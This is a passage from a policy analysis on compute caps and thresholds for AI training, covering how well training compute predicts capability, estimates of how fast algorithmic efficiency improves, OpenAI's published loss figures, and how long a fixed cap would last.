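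The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is also doubtful. It is an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, a later model. When Mertens and colleagues left out the estimates from the source of the GPT-4.5 figure, they still found that compute was the main driver of progress at the frontier.

For a cap, the best model that someone could build below it matters more than the average one. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated something close to this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They gathered scores on six benchmarks for about 5,000 existing models and tested more than 2,000 others themselves, nearly all with openly released weights. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models do not exceed after post-training.

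At 10^24 FLOP, this upper edge was 83% on a test of following instructions, 56% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on hard mathematics and 42% on graduate-level science questions. Zhang and colleagues used the 98th percentile because the highest scores can be misleading. One model with a billion parameters scored 83% on a set of reasoning puzzles, while the next best model built on the same base scored 36%. The test questions could have leaked into the training data, but Zhang and colleagues didn't investigate the cause.

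Zhang and colleagues tested whether the edge is stable over time by fitting it to the models of one period and checking it against those of the next three months. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the edge was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, newer models scored above it.

This is more favorable to a cap than the 32% figure, because a cap can work even if many models trained with a given amount of compute are weak, as long as the strongest ones are predictable. But knowing the compute improved the forecasts only modestly. Predicting a single score for all models, whatever their compute, gave an error only about a quarter larger. That may be partly because so many of the models were similar in size, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The test also covered only three months, and a cap might have to last for years.

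Compute seems to track general ability better than particular skills. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the six benchmarks to three underlying factors, only the first rose clearly with compute. If a dangerous skill depended mostly on the other two, a limit on compute would do little to contain it.

### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and took less than a tenth as much compute to train. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares the two models after pretraining alone, so differences in post-training don't affect the results. DeepSeek ran all the tests itself, under the same conditions for both models.

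| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 52.8 | 64.4 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 49.0 | 61.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.9 | 65.2 |
| C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese) | 72.5 | 90.1 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 82.7 | 82.9 |
| RACE-High (reading comprehension) | 56.8 | 51.3 |
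| Loss on varied text, in bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.542 | 0.548 |

DeepSeek-V3 was clearly better than Llama at mathematics, programming and Chinese, about equal in general knowledge and worse at reading comprehension. Much of the saving in compute came from its design, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion. DeepSeek had also raised the share of mathematics and code in its training data, which would help to explain why the model did so much better on tests of those subjects but predicted ordinary text about as well as Llama.

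Five months of general progress can explain only a small part of the difference. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls about 1.6-fold in five months, but the gap between these two models was more than elevenfold. That gap is well within the spread Mertens and colleagues found.

A cap of 10^25 FLOP would have forbidden Llama 3.1 405B and allowed DeepSeek-V3, although DeepSeek-V3 was stronger in mathematics and programming. If the cap was meant to keep out models as capable as Llama 3.1 405B, it would have failed within five months. Stopping DeepSeek-V3 as well would have required a cap below 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would also have stopped the weaker Llama 3.1 70B. The 70B model took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP if Meta trained it on the same roughly 15 trillion tokens as the 405B model, and it scored below the 405B model on every test in Meta's main comparison.

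The EU's compute threshold also falls between the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 and that of Llama 3.1 405B, but the AI Act lets Meta contest its model's classification and lets the Commission give DeepSeek-V3 the same classification.

### Hooker's critique and the defence of a rough filter

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. As quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Hooker called the link between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She concluded that fixed thresholds in law are "shortsighted" and will probably not reduce risk.

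One of Hooker's reasons is that developers can make a finished model more capable without adding to its training compute, for example by letting it reason at length or by choosing the best of many answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) adds that using more compute to run a model trained below a threshold could make it as capable as models above the threshold, though an older model might not be able to make good use of very large amounts.

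In later work, Hooker argued that larger models are no longer reliably better. Zhang and colleagues tested this claim and found that the answer depended on the task. The best models with 13 billion parameters reached about 94% on hard mathematics but only about 52% on MMLU-Pro, where larger models kept their lead. On this evidence, Hooker is right about some abilities but too pessimistic about the benefits of size for others, especially those that depend on broad knowledge.

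Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. In their account, compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. If each were 0.8 and their errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. Risk also depends on things that can't be measured by examining the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

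They still think Hooker overlooks what thresholds are for. In their view, compute should serve only as a first filter, and evaluations should then determine what developers must do. If a model turns out to be harmless, the developer should be able to drop precautions taken only because of the threshold. Compute also suits this job because a developer using the same methods can't reduce it without making the model weaker.

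*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) agrees that mistakes do little harm when a threshold only requires developers to register their models, but argues that rules that block a model's deployment need careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that regulators can adapt. The paper adds that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

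### Does the defence carry over to a cap?

Heim and Koessler's defence is a good answer to Hooker for triggers, but by their own reasoning it mostly fails for a cap. They propose that the cruder the proxy, the less burdensome and less final the requirements attached to it should be. A ban on training is about as burdensome and final as a requirement can get, and a cap would base that ban on a measure they consider very crude.

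A developer could dispute the cap only by training smaller models and extrapolating from them, because nobody can test a model that was never built. Regulators would have good reason to distrust such a forecast from a company that wanted permission. Nobody would learn how often the cap had blocked a harmless model, so the evidence for changing the cap would never include these errors.

The opposite mistake, allowing a dangerous model, is easier to catch because the model exists and can be examined. Most of the proposals include a lower threshold for monitoring, reporting or licensing, and regulators could examine models between that threshold and the cap much as they would under the AI Act. If they found a dangerous one, they could restrict it, provided nobody had already released or stolen its weights. A cap with a lower threshold therefore keeps part of the protection that Heim and Koessler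 describe, but only for models that the cap allows.

Supporters of a cap could reply that it can work without sorting models accurately, as long as it is low enough that even an unusually efficient model below it is safe. The spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found gives a rough estimate of the margin needed. If efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, one model in a hundred does at least as well as a typical model trained with about 30 times as much compute. For hard mathematics the factor is about 115. The cap would have to be lower by that factor than the compute at which a typical model becomes dangerous. Even then, one in a hundred models trained at the cap could be dangerous, which might still be too many.

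A margin of this size is justified if the harm would be irreversible and the benefits of larger models are modest by comparison. Scher and colleagues defend a cap of 10^24 FLOP on roughly these grounds. However, regulators would forbid many ordinary models that are no more dangerous than the most efficient ones below the cap. The margin is also useful only if somebody knows roughly where the danger begins for a typical model, and benchmark evidence doesn't show this.

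Heim and Koessler argue that compute alone shouldn't settle what a company must do, with one exception. They consider it acceptable if the threshold is so high that it affects only a few companies with ample resources. Their example is requiring large cloud providers to check who their customers are, which is far milder than a ban. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would come closer to meeting this condition than one of 10^24. But raising the cap makes this crude measure less safe as well as fairer to developers, because it leaves a smaller margin for unusually efficient models.

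## How fast is the compute needed for a given capability falling?

The training compute needed to reach a given capability has probably been falling several-fold each year, but estimates of the rate vary widely. Anson Ho reviewed them in 2026 for Epoch AI's newsletter and found error bars ranging from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

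Even the narrower range implies very different timelines. If a capability now requires 10^26 FLOP, the requirement would drop to 10^24 FLOP in about six and a half years at a twofold reduction per year, two years at tenfold, and about 14 months at fiftyfold.

### Catching up and pushing ahead

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a unit of training compute, given the methods and data in use. If a new method lets a developer match an older model with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Better data also raises efficiency, so the name is slightly misleading, and Ho prefers "software progress".

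Effective compute puts hardware and efficiency into one number:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gained since a reference date

A training run of 10^25 FLOP that uses methods five times as efficient as those of the reference date has an effective compute of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It should produce a model about as good as one trained with the old methods and five times as many operations.

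Ho compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, with GPT-3, from 2020. The two used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU. Ho used the scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning models to estimate how much more compute the older methods would have needed to do as well, and found an efficiency gain of two- to fivefold a year.

Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Anyone can observe it when a later model matches an earlier one with less training compute. Progress at the frontier is the amount by which better methods improve the best models. It is harder to measure because researchers would need to know how good a model the old methods would have produced with today's budgets, and nobody spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model with old methods to find out.

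Catch-up may well be the faster of the two rates, because followers know that the capability is attainable, often know roughly how the leader achieved it, and can train on the leader's outputs. The catch-up rate also matters more for a cap, because it determines how soon developers can reach a known capability with less compute than the limit.

### Lines through the cheapest models

The simplest way to estimate catch-up is to pick a test score and record each model that reaches it with less training compute than any earlier model. The slope of a line fitted to those models, with compute on a logarithmic scale plotted against release date, gives the annual rate of decline.

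The rate is hard to measure because developers differ so much at any one time in how much compute they need for a given capability. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 came out five months apart, and a line through those two models alone would show a fall of about 350-fold a year, most of it due to the difference between Meta's methods and DeepSeek's.

The highest estimate that Barnett cites, 60-fold a year, comes from Aaron Scher, the lead author of the draft agreement with a cap of 10^24 FLOP. In December 2025 Scher scored models released between March 2023 and September 2025 by their average on ten benchmarks, then fitted a line for each score threshold, with thresholds five points apart. The median line fell 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the thresholds Scher trusted most was 57-fold, which Scher rounded to 60.

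The individual lines ranged from about twofold to about 30,000-fold. The steepest began with xAI's Grok 3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold about a week later with far less compute, according to outside estimates. xAI had probably used far more compute than the score required, since nobody had made training that much more efficient in a week.

One critic argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B accounted for the whole result, because their developers had apparently used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher reran the analysis without either model. The median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell to 44-fold. The critic accepted that their claim was wrong.

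The critic still thought the method overstated progress, because newer models are more likely to have been trained to do well on popular benchmarks and part of reasoning models' scores comes from extra compute used while answering. But the critic also considered threefold a year too low for catch-up, and predicted that the compute needed to reach one high score would fall about 13-fold over the following year. That is close to Scher's overall estimate of 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. By the end, they disagreed much more about how far to trust the method than about the rate.

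Comparing two models from the same company removes some of the noise. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and trained it with roughly a tenth as much compute. The two were about equally capable before post-training, and the newer model was better afterwards. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls about 40-fold a year. This is only one pair, though, and Scher chose both models partly because they were unusually efficient for their time.

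Ho has found line-fitting results as high as 5^12-fold (more than 200 million-fold) a year. Such numbers are obviously wrong, and Ho prefers the median across many lines. Scher's 16-fold is such a median, so it deserves more weight than the better-known 60-fold.

### Statistical models of compute, date and performance

The other approach is to assume an equation linking compute, date and performance, and fit it to many models at once. Ho and colleagues did this in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), using 230 models from 2012 to 2023. They extended a scaling law like the one Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, so that each parameter and training token could count for more in later years.

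*Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen 2.8-fold a year. The threefold figure at the bottom of Barnett's range comes from this estimate. The uncertainty was wide even then. The published version gives a range of 2 to 22 months for the halving time, or 64-fold to 1.5-fold a year. It also concludes that growth in compute had improved performance more than better algorithms had.

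The equation treats all developers as equally efficient at any given date, which is clearly false. Ho's review reports an objection from another researcher, Parker Whitfill, that this kind of assumption could make the estimate much too high or too low. The true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate, which would reduce a threefold annual gain to about 13% a year. Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

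*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), another paper by Ho and colleagues, allows efficiency to differ from model to model. Its equation is

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The number k is how much capability rises for each unit increase in ln(training compute) when the methods stay the same, and b is the quality of a model's methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.168 from models that shared a training recipe. They then calculated b for every other model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. To hold capability constant as b rises, ln(training compute) has to fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77, each year. Since e^1.77 is about 5.9, the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

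The calculation depends heavily on k. If k were 0.10, the same data would imply that the compute needed falls about 20-fold a year. Scher pointed out that the estimate of k rests on just 12 models, all from three generations of Meta's Llama. When Ho and colleagues fitted lines to their data as a check, they got results from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold.

Both approaches suffer from a shortage of published compute figures and from benchmarks that stop being informative once most models score near the maximum. Models can also improve on a benchmark without getting much better at real work, which would make progress look faster than it is. But Ho says that none of the published estimates fully captures gains in post-training, which would make progress look too slow.

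So Ho's tenfold estimate is a judgement about how these errors balance out, and Ho admits the estimate might change from day to day. The evidence supports "several-fold a year" much better than it supports any single number.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If developers had become ten times more efficient each year, they would have become about a million times more efficient in that time. Ho doubts that new algorithms could explain such a large gain, because the two models are not that different in design.

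Part of the answer may be that some methods help large runs far more than small ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training models with old and new methods at a range of sizes. The biggest change they studied was from the LSTM, the standard design for language models before 2017, to the transformer, which nearly all large language models now use. According to Ho's review, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

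If the gain follows a power law, those two results give

efficiency gain ∝ C^0.42

so each tenfold increase in compute makes the transformer's advantage about 2.6 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues' own extrapolation gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP.

As a result, an estimate based only on dates can mistake the effect of scaling up for algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite a finding that the compute used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. The formula above implies that if developers had switched to transformers, invented nothing more and kept scaling up at that pace, the transformers' efficiency compared with LSTMs of the same size would still have appeared to grow about 1.8-fold a year.

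Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and to the finding by Hoffmann and colleagues that developers should train smaller models on more data. The benefits of both changes grow with compute. At the compute frontier, the total gain is about 2.2-fold a year.

Scale may also explain why estimates of the transformer's efficiency gain differ so much. *Algorithmic progress in language models* puts the gain at 7.2-fold, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), which sorts innovations by whether they depend on compute, puts it at 20- to 50-fold and notes earlier research in which LSTMs were more efficient at small scales. If the gain depends on the size of the training run, no single figure will be right for all runs.

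The main weakness of Gundlach and colleagues' study is that its experiments were small. None used more than 10^18 FLOP, and those with LSTMs used less than 10^17. The figure for 10^23 FLOP is therefore an extrapolation over at least five orders of magnitude, and 10^23 is only a tenth of the lowest proposed cap. The study also leaves out better data and post-training.

Steven Byrnes goes further in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* and calls the eight-month halving time mostly an artefact of the method. Apart from the transformer and the correction by Hoffmann and colleagues, Byrnes thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, and several parts of this estimate are guesses.

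How much scale inflates an estimate also depends on the length of the period it covers. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the efficiency gain appears to be about 3.3-fold. If the company instead used the new methods with only 10^25 FLOP, matching the result with the old methods might take 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a gain of only 2.5-fold.

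The bias in this example is modest because compute grew only threefold between the two measurements. Over a decade in which compute grows a millionfold, the bias could account for most of the measured progress. Estimates that reach back to 2012 are therefore most at risk of this bias. Scher's estimate covers only two and a half years, so scale probably explains less of the progress it measures.

For a fixed capability, scale-dependent methods should bring diminishing returns, because they help less in smaller training runs and developers learn to reach the same score with smaller and smaller runs. Ho and colleagues' equation doesn't account for this because it has a constant rate of decline in the compute needed.

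### Better data

Ho thinks better data accounts for much of the rest, and perhaps for most of the total. Developers used to train on web pages with little filtering. They now filter heavily, pay experts to write examples and generate synthetic data aimed at particular tasks. Ho also observes that models improved over the year before the review without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that improvement, unlike methods that depend on larger runs.

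Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a state-of-the-art published model design and a state-of-the-art public collection of training text. They trained models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest size, six years of improvements in data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and improvements in design over the same period cut it 3.7-fold.

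The two kinds of gain were mostly independent, so they can be multiplied. Together they come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to absorb a lot of poor text. They also think compute savings understate what better designs achieved, since many of those designs made very large runs possible. Their largest run used a hundred-thousandth as much compute as the lowest proposed cap would allow, so the 12 to 3.7 split may be quite different for the models that a cap would affect.

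*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, the same research team's follow-up to Gundlach and colleagues' study, is more sceptical about data. It uses records from a public contest in which entrants train a small model to a set loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. They all use the same data, and the starting design resembles GPT-2's from 2019. Entrants have cut the compute needed about 30-fold, which the post treats as seven years of progress at 1.6-fold a year.

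Adding improvements in data raises the total to about 300-fold, or 2.2-fold a year. But OpenAI trained GPT-2 with many passes over a small collection of text, and much of the extra gain comes from making a single pass over more text. The post estimates that better text, in a collection of the same size, accounted for only a two- to fourfold gain over the period. It attributes more of the progress on specialised tests, such as advanced mathematics, to data.

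The choice of test probably explains some of this disagreement. Training on educational text makes a model better at exam questions, but may not help it much in predicting ordinary writing.

| Source | Evidence | Annual fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 230 models, 2012–2023, statistical model | About 3-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmark scores, statistical model | About 6-fold |
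| Scher | Models of 2023–2025, fitted lines | 16-fold (median) to 57-fold (weighted average) |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Experiments up to 10^18 FLOP, extrapolated to 10^23 | About 2.2-fold |
| Patel and Han | Experiments up to 10^19 FLOP, 2019–2025 | About 1.9-fold |
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | Contest records for small models | 1.6-fold, or 2.2-fold with better data |
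| Ho's review | Judgement, including post-training | 10-fold (80% interval 2 to 50) |

In all the controlled experiments, the compute needed for a given capability falls about twofold a year, much more slowly than in the estimates from released models. The experiments cover only published methods, small runs and pretraining. Released models also benefit from companies' unpublished methods, post-training and the outputs of stronger models, so twofold looks more like a lower bound than an alternative to Ho's tenfold. The estimates from released models apply to the models people build, but they are also affected by benchmark tuning and bad guesses about compute.

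### OpenAI's loss figures

Nearly all of this evidence stops in 2025. The most important new source for 2026 is *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), published on 22 November by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. It gives the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models, figures that companies rarely release. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the series runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and includes an unreleased internal model.

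Two days later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed the series in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The paper describes 13 models that OpenAI tested on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. METR fitted two straight lines to the losses, leaving out the internal model, and found a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

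By these lines, loss fell by about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, and by about 0.12 in the next nine months. Scaling laws predict that the fall will slow, because each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by less than the one before. The faster fall therefore requires a sharp rise in effective compute, unless the measurement is flawed.

The series doesn't match the broader record of capability very well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models became far more capable. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

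The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when loss broke from its trend but the ECI and another capability index, the MCI, did not. METR researchers have suggested a reason, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). Models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens, for example by reasoning longer. If the newest models gain less from this than earlier ones did, a much better base model could lead to only an ordinary rise in test scores. METR offered this as a hypothesis, in a note it had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

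### Was OpenAI catching up with itself?

Another explanation is that OpenAI had fallen behind in pretraining and then recovered. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years before the break. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of improvements together, and then scaled up quickly with compute it hadn't been able to use before. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have left time for this scale-up, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months.

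gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out. It is a plausible explanation because it needs no change in how fast researchers find improvements. They could have made steady progress throughout, with the benefits reaching OpenAI's base models all at once. If so, the steep line since February is a poor guide to 2027.

A similar dispute surrounds Anthropic. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) discusses a METR investigation that found that capability at Anthropic improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. METR attributed most of the continuing speed-up to AI doing research, though it had to redact its reasons.

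Cotra explains that effective compute is the product of training compute and efficiency, so on a logarithmic scale their growth rates add up. For the growth rate of effective compute to double while training compute kept growing at its old pace, the growth rate of efficiency would have had to more than double, by a factor of perhaps 2.5 to 3.

The annual rate this implies depends on the rate before the speed-up. If efficiency had been improving threefold a year, growth 2.5 times as fast would mean about 16-fold a year. If it had been improving tenfold a year, the new rate would be more than 300-fold. The second figure is hard to believe, so tenfold may be too high for Anthropic's earlier progress, or the speed-up in efficiency may have been smaller than 2.5 times.

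Another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, doubts that Anthropic's speed-up is anything new. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, breaks down the ECI by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may just have got the same boost from reinforcement learning a year later.

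These two objections are similar, and both are reasons not to treat one company's jump as the rate for the whole field. But they don't rule out a real acceleration in 2026, and the redacted evidence may be stronger than what METR could publish.

### From loss to compute efficiency

Even if OpenAI's loss figures are accurate, they aren't enough to calculate how much more efficient its training became. Loss can fall because a company uses more compute, uses compute better, or trains on data that is more like the test. OpenAI's series lists each model's loss and date, but not its training compute.

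Converting a fall in loss into effective compute also requires knowing how much of the loss is reducible. Suppose the scaling exponent of about 0.18 from Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected equation holds for OpenAI's code. If the reducible loss was 0.60 in February 2026, a fall of 0.156 over a year would mean effective compute had grown about fivefold. If it was 0.30, the same fall would mean nearly 60-fold growth. If a company had also increased its training compute fivefold, its efficiency would not have improved in the first case and would have improved about 12-fold in the second.

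Under the same assumptions, the earlier fall of 0.022 a year would mean that effective compute grew by only about 20% to 50% annually, even though compute alone was growing about fourfold a year across notable models. Either OpenAI's pretraining had stalled, as gw believes, or the measurements before 2026 are misleading.

The measurements may be misleading. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, introduced with GPT-4o in 2024. If the newer system produces fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, so the average loss per token rises even if the model is just as good. That would hide some of the progress made before 2026 and exaggerate the contrast with later progress. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that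 OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

The sample also consists entirely of OpenAI's own code. A model could improve on it because OpenAI added more code to the training data, without a comparable gain in biology or persuasion. Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect improvements in reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve in December. That curve also falls over time, but it too plots loss against date, so it can't separate efficiency from compute any better than the first curve can.

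OpenAI could answer much of the question by publishing the training compute of the 13 models. Davidson describes a comparison that would be even more useful, in which a company trains a model with its 2026 methods and the amount of compute it used in 2025, then works out how much compute its 2025 methods would have needed to match that model. This would isolate the gain for a fixed amount of training compute, which is what anyone setting a cap most needs to know.

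## Can a cap stay at the same capability level while training grows more efficient?

A fixed FLOP cap can't stay at the same capability level, because better methods let developers train more capable models each year with the compute it allows. Governments could keep lowering the cap, but each cut would make it harder to enforce. They could also try to slow the improvement in methods, which is why Scher and colleagues would restrict AI research as well as training.

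### How long a fixed cap lasts

Suppose a capability takes C₀ FLOP to reach today, the cap is C, and the compute needed falls g-fold each year. After t years the capability takes C₀/g^t FLOP. Developers can reach it legally once this amount has dropped to C:

C₀ / g^t = C

Solving for t gives the cap's lifetime in years:

t = ln(C₀/C) / ln(g)

The table shows the lifetime for the lowest and highest rates that Barnett cites, threefold and sixtyfold a year, and for Ho's best guess of tenfold.

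| Compute the capability needs today | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the cap | 2.1 years | 1 year | Under 7 months |
| 100 times the cap | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 times the cap | 6.3 years | 3 years | 1.7 years |

The leading models of December 2026 took around 10^27 FLOP to train. If governments imposed a cap of 10^24 FLOP now and never changed it, developers could legally match those models in about three years if training efficiency improved tenfold each year.

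A plan for a halt lasting decades cannot rely on a fixed cap alone, because each extra factor of ten in the margin adds only the same amount of time. If training becomes g times more efficient each year, a cap that has to last T years must start g^T times below the compute that the capability needs. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades. Even ten years would take a margin of about 59,000 if efficiency triples each year, and ten billion if it grows tenfold. *A Narrow Path* aims for at least 20 years, which at the threefold rate means a margin of about 3.5 billion. Its cap of 10^27 FLOP would last that long only if the capability it must exclude would take more than 3 × 10^36 FLOP with today's methods.

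The formula gives the date for a typical developer, but the most efficient developers would reach the capped capability sooner. Given the spread that Mertens and colleagues measured, about one model in a hundred does as well as a typical model trained with 30 times as much compute. A developer that efficient would arrive ln(30)/ln(g) years earlier, which is about three years at the threefold rate and a year and a half at the tenfold rate. A tenfold margin would offer no protection against such a developer, even on the first day.

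C₀ is also uncertain. Researchers can estimate how much compute a capability took if some model already has it, but for a capability that no model has reached, such as superintelligence, C₀ is a guess. If the guess is ten times too high, the cap expires two years early at the threefold rate.

### Why a trigger has to rise and a cap has to fall

By contrast, a regulator has to raise a trigger meant to catch only the most advanced models, because training budgets keep growing and more models cross it each year.

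Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how quickly this will happen. They assumed that total AI compute would grow about fourfold a year and that 30% to 40% of it would go to training models for release. They divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

| Line | Models above it in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 (median) | 90% interval |
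|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The forecast is probably too low for models well behind the frontier, because it extrapolates from a database of notable models that leaves out many smaller ones. But not all of the models would fall under EU or American law, since developers will release some only in other countries.

Later figures are broadly consistent with the forecast. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. At a steady growth rate, there would be a little over 100 at the end of 2028, which is above Kumar and Manning's median but well inside their range. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that observers expected tens more models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months, which also fits. Both sources give predictions, however, rather than counts of existing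 models.

It is hard to count the models above a compute threshold because companies rarely publish how much compute they use. To find models that may exceed 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI has searched leaderboards for those that score at least as well as the weakest models known to exceed it, such as the original GPT-4. As training methods improve, more models will reach those scores with less than 10^25 FLOP, so a high score becomes weaker evidence of high compute each year. The uncertainty can be large. Erben and colleagues' forecasts for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP.

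Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's trigger to 10^26 FLOP, mainly because the present one would catch more models than regulators can examine, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They add that society may adapt to a capability, for example by building defences against its misuse, which is another reason to raise a trigger over time. Better training methods are a reason to lower it, but Erben and colleagues would do so only as a last resort, because a lower trigger would also catch many old models.

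Most of this reasoning doesn't apply to a cap. Regulators don't need staff to examine models above a cap, because nobody may train them. Lowering a cap on new training runs doesn't affect old models. Society's adaptation could justify raising a cap that guards against misuse, but it is a weak argument if the danger is superintelligence, because the proposals' supporters don't expect society to be able to adapt to that. The main remaining reason to change a cap is better training methods, which always require a lower one.

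A neglected trigger is also easier to notice than a neglected cap. If a trigger is too low, companies face unnecessary paperwork and complain, and governments take up their case, as France and Germany did over the EU's threshold. Developers have no reason to object to a cap that is too high, since it lets them legally train better models, so the regulator may learn of the problem only after seeing what those models can do.

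A proposal with both a cap and a lower threshold needs to move them together. Under an effective cap, the largest runs stop growing, so the lower threshold doesn't need to rise. A lower threshold such as Scher and colleagues' 10^22 FLOP lets inspectors see models that are approaching the dangerous level. It has to fall along with the cap because those models take less compute as methods improve.

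### Which methods of adjustment suit a cap?

One attractive option for a trigger is to set the line relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a line at one-tenth of the largest run's compute would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, although the 90% interval runs from 6 to 35. If the largest runs now use around 10^27 FLOP, this method would put the line at 10^26, the figure Erben and colleagues recommend.

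Erben and colleagues see drawbacks even for triggers. Developers couldn't plan around a threshold that depends on their rivals, and a leading company could move it by choosing when to disclose a large training run. The threshold also doesn't account for better training methods.

Setting a cap relative to the largest recent training run would not keep it at the same capability level. Before the cap took effect, the limit would rise as the largest runs grew, when it should fall as training becomes more efficient. Afterwards, the largest legal run would be whatever the cap allowed. A cap set at one-tenth of the largest recent run would then drop tenfold at every update, however fast or slowly methods were improving, and a cap set equal to the largest run would never move.

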